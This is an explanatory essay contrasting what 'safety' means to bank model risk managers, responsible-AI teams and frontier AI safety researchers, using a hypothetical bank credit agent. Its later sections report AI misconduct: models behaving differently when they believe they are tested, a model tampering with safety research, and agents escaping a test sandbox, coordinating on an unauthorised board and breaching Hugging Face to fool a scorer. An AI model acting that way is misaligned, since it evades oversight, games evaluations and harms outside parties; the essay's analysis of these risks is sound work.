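# What "safety" means to bank model risk managers, responsible-AI teams and frontier AI safety researchers

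## Who are the three groups, and what is each responsible for?

Banks, technology companies and AI developers all employ people to find problems in AI systems before those problems cause harm. Model risk managers list, test, approve and monitor a bank's models so that errors or misuse do not harm the bank. Responsible-AI teams work mostly in companies that build AI products or offer them to the public, and they review those products for unfairness, loss of privacy, opacity and other harm to people. Frontier AI safety researchers study the most capable general-purpose models. They worry about severe harm, such as help with a serious cyberattack, and about harm that the model itself might pursue.

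All three groups talk about risk and safety, but they learned the words from different sources. Bank model risk managers got them from their regulators, responsible-AI teams from research on discrimination by algorithms, and frontier safety researchers from arguments about machines more capable than people. These different origins hardly mattered while a loan-pricing formula and an experimental chatbot had different owners, but they matter now that a bank can build a single system with something for all three groups to check.

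### The systems they check

Bankers and AI engineers use the word "model" differently. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), American bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. For example, a statistical credit-scoring model uses a borrower's income, debts and record of late payments to estimate the probability of default. Its builders fit a formula to past loans, weighting each input so that the formula's estimates match actual repayment as closely as possible. A reviewer can ask why late payments count for so much and, a year later, compare the predicted defaults with the real ones.

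A large language model is also made by fitting numbers to data, but it is a neural network with billions of these numbers, called weights, which is too many to read in that way. Developers adjust the weights until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts ordinary software, whose rules people program explicitly, with these systems, which learn their rules and store them in "inscrutable weights". So when two people disagree about what a language model will do with an odd request, they mostly have to try it and see.

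The most capable of these general-purpose systems are called frontier models. A frontier developer trains a model once, at great cost, and many customers then use it for many purposes. A customer that builds its own service on the model is called a deployer. The developer knows how it trained the model but usually knows little about each use. The deployer knows its own customers but cannot see the training data or the weights.

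An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The deployer's software gives the language model a list of tools, such as "look up an account" or "send a message". When the model outputs a tool's name and the details needed to use it, the software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. This repeats until the task is finished.

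A hypothetical bank buys access to a frontier model and builds an agent to answer its customers. The agent can look up an account, query the bank's existing credit-scoring model, and raise or cut a credit limit. One night a customer writes that she has a new job and asks to raise her limit from $3,000 to $5,000. The agent retrieves her history and score, raises the limit, and tells her it has done so. No employee reviews the decision before it takes effect. The bank is the deployer of this system, which combines a scoring formula built by its own staff with a language model built by an outside developer.

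### Bank model risk managers

Traders used formal models for years before anyone had the job of checking them. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) dates the first independent validation groups inside American banks to the mid to late 1990s. It also describes the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which failed in 1998. In a typical trade, the fund bought corporate bonds and bet against US Treasuries as a hedge. It assumed a correlation of around 96% between the two, which implied monthly volatility of about 8.1%. At a correlation of 90%, the volatility would have been 13.6%, and at 85%, 19.2%. The fund's arithmetic was correct, but someone needed to question the 96% assumption, because the real correlation had been as low as 75% in 1992.

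The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described that job in *Model Validation*, a nine-page bulletin issued on 30 May 2000. The OCC reported several cases in which bankers had relied on wrong price or exposure estimates, or had read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences. In many more cases, only luck had prevented large losses. The OCC wanted validators to be as independent as possible from the people who built the model. Before a model went into production, validators were to document their tests and their reasons for calling it valid. Internal audit was to make sure that every model had formal approval, which model risk managers still sign today.

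Brown and colleagues, who had built and validated such models themselves, call blind faith in badly specified models a significant contributor to the financial crisis. Their main example is the Gaussian copula, a formula for how likely it is that many loans default together, which banks used to value bundles of debt. It treated correlation as a constant. According to a magazine account they quote, investment banks regularly phoned the Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie to have the formula explained, and every time he warned them that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. The banks used it anyway. More broadly, of 16 institutions that had published an estimate of the capital they needed to absorb extreme losses, four went on to lose at least one and a half times that amount in a year.

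So the weakness was often known, but nobody with the power to act on it did. The Federal Reserve and OCC responded with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 and which replaced the 2000 bulletin (OCC, 2011). It extended model risk management beyond validation to a model's whole life, from first design to retirement. The business unit that uses a model owns the risk. Separate control staff run the independent review and should have the authority to restrict the model's use. Internal audit checks that both do their part, and the board is ultimately responsible.

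This raised the standing of model risk groups. Previously, according to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, a bank had a handful of validators signing off individual models, traders often controlled the models they used, and the board seldom heard about any of it. By 2015 Brown and colleagues commonly saw banks with 50 to 150 models built just for the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. Each model took four to eight weeks to validate, and the model risk groups were approaching the size of the modelling groups.

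On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed, but is otherwise less strict. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. Some dealers had thought the 2011 definition of a model broad enough to cover Excel spreadsheets. The agencies narrowed it by adding the word "complex" and excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic. They also left out generative and agentic AI.

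JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes an independent function called Model Risk Governance and Review. Developers and users build and test a model, then refer it to this group, which challenges the method and assumptions, may demand more testing, and assesses whether the model suits its specific purpose. The group approves new models and material changes before use. The bank assigns models to tiers by complexity and importance, and the tier determines how senior the approver must be. A business can sometimes start using a model before approval, perhaps with a cap on trading in the meantime. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) states that banks using their own models to calculate regulatory capital should make a particular senior manager responsible for the whole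 framework for managing model risk.

### Responsible-AI teams

Responsible-AI teams draw their ideas from research on how automated decisions affect people, rather than from a founding bulletin. Researchers found that a system trained on past decisions can repeat the discrimination in them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the field's view that unfair results come from a whole social and technical system that carries old inequities forward, so a better formula alone may not fix them. The field gathered around two conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). It put the experience of affected communities at the centre, though with "various levels of rigour and success", according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026).

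In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) describe years of largely fruitless outside pressure on Silicon Valley over ethics, followed by a sudden increase in money and hiring. They call the new staff "ethics owners" because companies say that whoever is answerable for a project owns it. They are somewhat skeptical of the trend, calling ethics "arguably the hottest product in Silicon Valley's hype cycle".

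Microsoft says its Office of Responsible AI sets governance rules, gives legal advice, works on public policy and guides product teams through sensitive uses and new technology. That is a much wider role than a bank validator's. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, which the OECD publishes, defines a use as sensitive if it could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. An agent that cuts credit limits would plausibly qualify. Product teams must notify the office of any use they classify as sensitive and go through extra governance steps. The company also runs an impact assessment, in which teams consider uses a system was never designed or evaluated for. The resulting documents cover who could be hurt and how, while a bank's validation report covers whether a model's estimates are sound.

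These are the company's own descriptions, so they are better evidence of the intended process than of how often anyone stops partway through it. The company also sets the remit. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists among its measures training for older adults hit by AI-enabled fraud and better performance in languages that training data covers poorly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page describes a "comprehensive re-engineering" of the internal standard in response to agents, which link several models and tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

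### Frontier AI safety researchers

Frontier AI safety began as an argument, well before there were frontier models to test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, was founded in 2000. It worries, as its staff put it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), that humanity will build systems smarter than people without knowing how to give them goals compatible with human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known versions of this argument. If such a system could not be corrected once built, researchers would have to work out how to set its goals before it is built.

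What turned this into something an engineer could do on a Monday morning was a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed machine learning systems. They deliberately put superintelligence to one side, on the grounds that extreme scenarios make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their example was an office cleaning robot, and they gave it five ways to go wrong:

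- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest path (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away someone's phone because asking people about every object would cost too much (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a new mopping strategy on an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It takes habits from the office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

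They also noted that a system that only makes recommendations to people has fairly limited potential for harm, while one with direct control can do things that people may not be able to correct. The hypothetical bank gives its agent direct control when it lets the agent change the limit itself.

Not everyone accepts this account of the field's origins. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of the research, argues that attention to existential risk has overshadowed decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems. The 2016 paper lends some support to this criticism, since it discusses that older work at length. But people who took up the agenda went on to senior positions. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, a frontier developer, and Paul Christiano, another co-author, later led AI safety work at the US government's institute.

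Safety teams at frontier AI developers now test new models before public release. They run capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, and they red-team it, deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. They are responsible for judging the model against the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers to test for and what to do at each threshold. After the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, governments created AI safety institutes as counterparts to these teams in the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada (*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025). Several have since changed their names. The same paper notes that the institutes appeared just as large technology companies were scaling back their internal safety measures.

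*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) strongly supported work on fairness and privacy but left it to others, and that division has largely persisted. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The split may be less clean than that figure suggests, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had matched keywords from both sides. The study had no category for bank validators.

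### What each would ask first

At the hypothetical bank, the model risk manager would first ask what the agent bases its decisions on, and whether anyone independent of its builders has shown that this is good enough for setting credit limits. The responsible-AI team would ask whether customers with the same ability to repay get different limits because of who they are or how they write, and how a customer whose limit has dropped can find out why. The frontier safety researcher, who works for the model's developer and may never hear of this bank, would ask what the underlying model could do with tools like the agent's if a criminal persuaded it to help, or if it began pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

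## What does each group mean by "safe"?

Suppose all three reviewers are satisfied with the answers they get, and each signs a form that reads "this agent is safe". The model risk manager means that the agent's mistakes will not cost the bank more than it has agreed to bear. The responsible-AI reviewer means that the agent will not treat customers badly. The frontier safety researcher means that the underlying model will not help a criminal do something terrible, or attempt it unprompted. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true, but an executive who sees the three signed forms may wrongly conclude that all three reviewers checked the same thing.

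### Banks and the word "financial"

Bankers talk about model risk and rarely call a model safe or unsafe. SR 11-7, the regulators' 2011 guidance, defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Its examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. In April 2026, SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies, narrowed the definition to "adverse financial consequences".

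The extra word matters most to a validator who finds that a scoring formula turns away good borrowers. That was arguably an adverse consequence in itself under the 2011 wording, but under the 2026 wording the validator has to show how it would have a financial consequence. The agencies do not specify for whom, but their examples all concern the bank, namely losses, errors in its financial statements, and flawed financial or risk decisions. The validator can often show such a consequence, since lending discrimination is illegal and the agencies can still act on violations of law that stem from poorly managed models. But the 2026 wording does not cover a harm that is legal and costs the bank nothing.

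Both versions cover misuse as well as error. A formula that works well for credit cards may be wrong for mortgages, and the agencies count using it there as high model risk. They also tie the amount of risk to materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on its output. A bad formula that sets the terms of 50 small loans therefore carries little model risk, even if it harms the borrowers.

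When bankers use the word "safe", they usually say "safe and sound" and mean the bank. *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (regreport.info, 2025) quotes the OCC as wanting banks to manage financial risks while "operating in a safe and sound manner". The legal opposite is an "unsafe or unsound practice". John Horne, who chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress the classic definition in 1966. He defined it, roughly, as imprudent conduct that could bring abnormal risk or loss to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that insure deposits, and did not include borrowers. Recent policy has moved further toward this focus on the bank. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners in August 2026 to focus on material financial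 risks.

In this sense, "safe and sound" applies to the bank rather than to its models. A bank can use a mediocre model and remain sound if it knows the model is mediocre and limits its reliance on it.

### Two standard definitions that pull apart

Two international standards documents illustrate the difference. ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the organisation chooses the objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees that write product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on society's current values, so a manufacturer cannot make a lift safe by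 deciding for itself that injuries to passengers are acceptable.

Model risk management closely resembles ISO 31000. An assessor can draw conclusions about a system from ISO 31000, although the standard doesn't set a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the hypothetical bank's agent raises 10,000 credit limits in a year. The bank expects $900,000 in extra interest and $300,000 in extra default losses, but estimates that those losses could reach $700,000 in a bad year. It would still make $200,000 that year, which meets its objective of making money even in a bad year, so an assessor using ISO 31000 can approve the programme.

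Suppose 30 of those customers are compulsive gamblers who skip their medicine to keep up the payments. They never default, so the bank's accounts list them among its best customers, and they don't make its objective less certain. An assessor using Guide 51 would see a 0.3% chance of serious damage to someone's health, which a simple check for gambling transactions could reduce, and would probably refuse to call the programme safe.

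The bank could close this gap by making "no customer comes to harm" one of its objectives. ISO 31000 permits that but does not require it. An organization can also miss its objectives without injuring anyone. Long-Term Capital Management fell far short of its objectives, but its correlation estimates caused no injuries.

Guide 51 does not cover a customer who gets a lower limit for writing imperfect English, because that customer has suffered no injury or property damage. Engineers can still extend the method to such cases and put a bias complaint through the same procedure as a faulty brake. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written by the safety engineer Khlaaf (2023) for the security firm Trail of Bits, treats biased text from a language model as a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm. Khlaaf's worked example, which uses illustrative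 numbers, rates the hazard's severity as critical and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

### Which harms count as AI safety?

Responsible-AI teams generally begin with a long list of harms, but the word "safe" doesn't cover everything they check. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites a 2023 list that runs from misinformation and loss of privacy to over-reliance on chatbots and the energy used in training. The paper also points out that some work on AI ethics has little to do with harm. Someone may value transparency for its own sake, or ask who has the right to make a decision. On that view, the bank owes an explanation to a customer whose limit it has cut, even if the cut did her no harm.

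With frontier safety researchers the difficulty is that their official definitions are broader than their habits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini separate the concept people think they use from the one that guides them in practice. Asked to define AI safety, researchers tend to mention unintended behaviour or harm, with no minimum size. But the philosophers find a narrower concept at work, which they call the Catastrophic Conception: AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Their evidence includes the following:

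- A 2024 study of the community by Ahmed and colleagues found that its members generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events".
- A 2021 research agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI put its emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".
- Dalrymple and colleagues, in 2024, described "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced AI threatens human survival or permanently disempowers people.
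- A 2022 guide to the field by the researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across the board.

This evidence is suggestive, but it is a selection of quotations rather than a count. Most of them come from introductions and mission statements, where writers explain why their work matters and tend to cite the largest stakes. Ahmed and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they set out to describe the community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, which suggests that researchers in the field do not think only about the future. They reply that the narrow concept affects who gets recognition, because when two papers report similar experiments, the one that promises to help with future catastrophes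 is the one accepted as safety research.

Researchers also disagree about whether "safety" covers deliberate attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want "safety" to mean avoiding unintended harm and "security" to mean resisting people who attack the system on purpose. They compare two ways to protect a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals accidental corruption. But a forger can change the text and compute a new checksum, so protecting against forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. By this definition, an agent that misreads a customer's request and raises the wrong limit has a safety problem, while an agent that obeys instructions a fraudster has hidden in a message has a security problem. The distinction helps whoever has to fix the agent, but much of the field ignores it. The *International AI Safety Report*, as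 Lin and colleagues note, counts malicious use as a safety risk, and frontier developers' safety teams test for it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would like researchers to adopt the broad definition and mean it. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definitions sort events at the hypothetical bank quite differently:

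| Event | Model risk, 2026 wording | Guide 51 | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scoring formula underestimates defaults and the bank loses $5 million | Yes | No | Yes, if read literally | No |
| The agent gives lower limits to customers who write imperfect English but repay just as well | Only through fines or lost business | No | Yes | No |
| The agent raises limits for compulsive gamblers, who repay on time and fall ill | No | Yes | Yes | No |
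| A criminal gets the underlying model to help shut down a hospital's computers | No | Yes | Yes | If the attack is large enough |

The agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance, so the bank column applies their definition by analogy to everything except the scoring formula. The "yes" for the $5 million loss is slightly odd. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not specify whose harm counts, so a project to stop an AI trading system from losing its owner's money would seem to qualify as AI safety.

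### The argument for the broad definition

The philosophers' method is to ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. The argument goes like this:

1. The boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult, so people should choose a definition for what it does.
2. A definition of AI safety should do two jobs. It should explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI causes.
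3. Harm reduction explains what the projects have in common better than any narrower idea. Research on how models work inside, or on how they cope with unusual inputs, applies to small harms as much as to large ones. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces bomb-making instructions, namely the text in its training data.
4. A field that picks projects and experts purely by how much harm they would prevent will prevent more harm than a field that rules some of them out in advance.
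5. The broad definition therefore does both jobs best.

They use the same reasoning against what they call the Engineering Conception, which limits AI safety to the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, which has been central to the field. They also reject definitions that extend beyond harm, because the projects included would have nothing in common. They want shared conferences and journals, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

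The point about what the projects have in common is persuasive, at least for technical work. The claim that a broad field would prevent more harm is weaker because it is close to true by definition. It compares an ideal broad field, whose members judge every project correctly, with narrow fields that have built-in restrictions. Real funders make mistakes. They have many records of discrimination by algorithms and none of an AI catastrophe, so they may underestimate the risk of catastrophe. A protected budget for rare disasters could then prevent more harm than judging each project case by case. Bank regulators reason similarly when they require capital against extreme losses instead of letting each trader decide how much those losses matter.

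Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that research on catastrophes would lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they admit they suspect it does not. This reply will do little to reassure someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. By this point the two sides disagree about how likely catastrophe is and how much research can do about it, and no definition of "safety" will settle that.

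### Is an aligned system a safe one?

Khlaaf objects to AI researchers using "aligned" to mean "safe". In the definition Khlaaf uses, a value-aligned system has goals and behaviour that match human values. In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves. What those people want depends on their values, so alignment is a system requirement. A safety engineer instead asks who could still get hurt if the system does exactly what everyone wanted.

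Khlaaf illustrates this with a driverless car. One requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still violate the second.

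The gambling customers fit this argument well. The bank wanted the agent to raise limits for people who repay, and the customers wanted higher limits. The agent did what they all wanted, so it was aligned with everyone involved, but people still fell ill. Khlaaf concludes that developers who offer alignment as their safety measure "abdicate safety", and that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. Lin and colleagues contradict this by including alignment in safety, so the literature has no agreed definition.

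Alignment researchers can accept much of this. In 2018 Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and said such an AI could still misunderstand or make mistakes. Alignment by that definition therefore doesn't prove that an AI is safe.

Their best reply is that a model may have learned to pursue something nobody asked for, which is a hazard in exactly Khlaaf's sense. A safety engineer who analyses lane-changing software can assume that it has the purpose its designers gave it, and look for the harm that purpose might cause. Nobody can assume that about a large neural network because, as Khlaaf also observes, the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Unlike a faulty brake, a model with aims of its own could meet every safety requirement because it is being tested, and stop meeting them afterwards. Harding and Kirk-Giannini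 were not answering Khlaaf, but they support the reply when they write that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

Khlaaf seems right that evidence of alignment is not evidence of safety, but the reply also seems right that safety engineers cannot set alignment aside as somebody else's requirement. Misalignment alone does not show that a system is unsafe, since a model with strange goals and no access to tools might never hurt anyone. A safety assessment needs to estimate how likely the model is to pursue an unintended goal and how much damage it could do with the powers its deployer has given it. In 2023, Khlaaf called estimating failure probabilities in AI systems an open problem, and alignment researchers have not solved it.

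### "Model"

The agencies note that similar models at two banks can carry different risks, and that a bank should consider further analysis before it extends a model to a new use. So when a validator approves a model, the approval covers both a formula and its purpose, such as scoring credit card applicants.

At a frontier developer, "the model" usually means the weights, which are not tied to a particular use. When the developer reports that it has tested the model, it may have checked for help with cyberattacks and never considered credit limits. A bank officer who files that report as a validation makes a serious but understandable mistake. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of treating a bank's approval of its customer-service agent as evidence of what the same weights would do for a criminal elsewhere. At the hypothetical bank, "the model" could also mean the credit-scoring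 formula that the agent queries.

Khlaaf agrees with the bankers that safety should be assessed for a specific use. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that Khlaaf considers an assessment of all of them intractable, and recommends a separate one for each use. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from driverless cars, where it means a written description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

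Any bank validator would recognise this approach of assessing a model separately for each use. A frontier safety researcher would answer that some dangers come from what the model can do, whatever use it was approved for. If a model can give useful help with a weapon, the danger exists wherever a user can get it to answer, and anyone who steals the weights can use them outside the approved domain. Assessing each use is necessary for the bank, but it cannot replace an assessment of the model's capabilities.

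### "Superintelligence"

In AI research, superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best human experts in virtually every field. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it "an existing term of art" when President Trump began using it for AI in general. A week later, on 29 September 2026, Trump made his usage official with an executive order (number 14434, according to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in everything from letters to policy documents, though statutes keep the old term.

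*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of super intelligence, which points to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. The hypothetical bank's credit-scoring formula does this, though a lawyer could argue that a simple formula falls outside the rest of the definition, which describes systems that perceive an environment and build models of it automatically. But a fairly ordinary machine-learning system for spotting stolen cards probably meets the federal definition of super intelligence.

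The statutory definition may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. The deadline was 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the old statutory wording. Even a draft delivered on time would not have changed the law until Congress acted on it.

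The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, applies the term "super intelligence" to AI used in everyday banking. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service among the activities the framework covers. A frontier safety researcher who heard that American banks were using superintelligence to approve credit cards would misunderstand the term and be alarmed.

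Bankers can also misunderstand a word used in the researchers' sense. In the same week that Giella described agencies mixing the two names on their websites, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he meant dangerous advanced systems. A compliance officer who took the word in its new federal sense would think the proposed ban covered the bank's fraud filter. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to keep calling the technology artificial intelligence, so a bank there may have to describe the same filter to its federal examiner as SI and to a state official as AI.

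## What does each group expect to go wrong?

The three groups mean different things by "safe" largely because they worry about different failures. A threat model describes what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and who would suffer. The table below divides each group's threat model into the same four parts. Frontier safety researchers get two rows because misuse and misalignment have different causes.

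| Group | Cause | Path to harm | Victim | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank model risk managers | Wrong assumptions, bad data, use beyond a model's purpose, or one flaw in several models | Staff or software act on a wrong estimate | The bank | Losses exceed the bank's capital and it fails |
| Responsible-AI teams | Biased training data, careless handling of personal data, unreliable output, or no way to appeal | The product treats people unfairly, exposes their secrets, or tells them something false or degrading | Customers and the public | Huge numbers of people lose credit, work or benefits and cannot find out why |
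| Frontier safety researchers (misuse) | A person who wants to do harm | The model helps with a biological or cyber attack | Anyone within reach of the attack | Mass death |
| Frontier safety researchers (misalignment) | Training that leaves a model with ends nobody intended | The model uses its access against the wishes of the people in charge | The developer or deployer first, then possibly everyone | People permanently lose control of AI systems |

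### Errors, unfairness and attacks

Bankers assume that every model is wrong somewhere. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) traces this assumption to the 2011 guidance, which, by the paper's summary, states that builders cannot fully see a model's faults and that the bank bears the consequences. At the hypothetical bank, the builders of the scoring formula may have assumed that unemployment would stay low, or used records in which some branches entered monthly income as annual income. The bank may also misuse a sound formula. Perhaps the builders designed it to rank new applicants, but the agent uses it to decide how far to cut an existing customer's limit.

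A flaw that several models share is harder to spot. Suppose the bank's models for cards, mortgages and car loans all rely on the same unemployment forecast, and each would understate losses by $40 million in a recession. A risk committee that treats the three errors as unrelated will expect them to partly cancel out, but they would occur together and understate losses by $120 million in total.

Responsible-AI teams care less about totals. A formula might overestimate the risk of default by three percentage points for one group of customers and underestimate it by three points for another group of the same size. The errors cancel out on average, so the bank's losses may match its forecast, but customers in the first group get less credit than they should. The agent could also tell one customer about another's debts, invent a missed payment, or answer a complaint with an insult. If the bank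 offers no way to appeal, even an easily fixed mistake stays on the customer's record. And if many lenders buy the same system, they may all refuse a customer whom it misjudges.

Frontier safety researchers worry about misuse because a model can give people skills they lack. Ignorance has probably stopped some would-be attackers from making a biological weapon, and a model that corrected their mistakes could remove that obstacle. Cyber misuse seems to have reached banks already. The security company CrowdStrike thinks a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code in a hack of South Korean banks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Reuters, 13 October 2026).

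A misaligned model could cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how a model with powerful tools and permissions inside an organisation might use them on its own initiative to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. For example, a model might alter the results of AI safety research. This would cause no immediate harm, but the false results might lead the developer to trust a later, more capable model. People could lose control of AI through a series of such steps, each making the next harder to detect.

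### A tool that errs and an agent that acts

A credit-scoring formula produces a score only when someone runs it. It always gives the same application the same score, whether the application comes from a validator's test file or a real customer. So a validator can measure the formula's errors on a sample of past loans and expect similar errors on similar loans.

An agent undermines this reasoning even if it has no ends of its own. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, list four differences between an agent and a traditional bank model:

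- It can take different steps in response to identical requests, because chance enters at every stage of its reasoning.
- It chooses which tools to use while it works.
- It can hand work to other agents, whose condition its owner may not know.
- An outside developer can change the underlying language model without the bank changing anything.

They argue that a one-off validation covers only the paths the agent took during the tests. Monitoring its outputs may not help either, since an agent can keep approving the same share of requests while its reasons for approving them change.

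A misaligned agent would be worse, because its behaviour could depend on whether anyone was testing it. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or shaping an evaluation. In an early experiment, Anthropic told Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. At the time, Anthropic had seen no agentic misalignment in real deployments.

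A test provides much less evidence of safety if a misaligned model can recognise it. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and knows that a well-behaved model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 2%. But if a misaligned model can recognise the test and therefore passes 98% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.9%. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because the model can recognise those too.

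The reviewer then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. One source is an experiment that reruns the model in a changed situation. Another is what models do when a test goes wrong and they reach the real world, which happened several times in 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the attack.

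OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in an isolated environment, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. On 8 July, agents began to get past the isolation and onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

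OpenAI let in three outside investigators for six days, two from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

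Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

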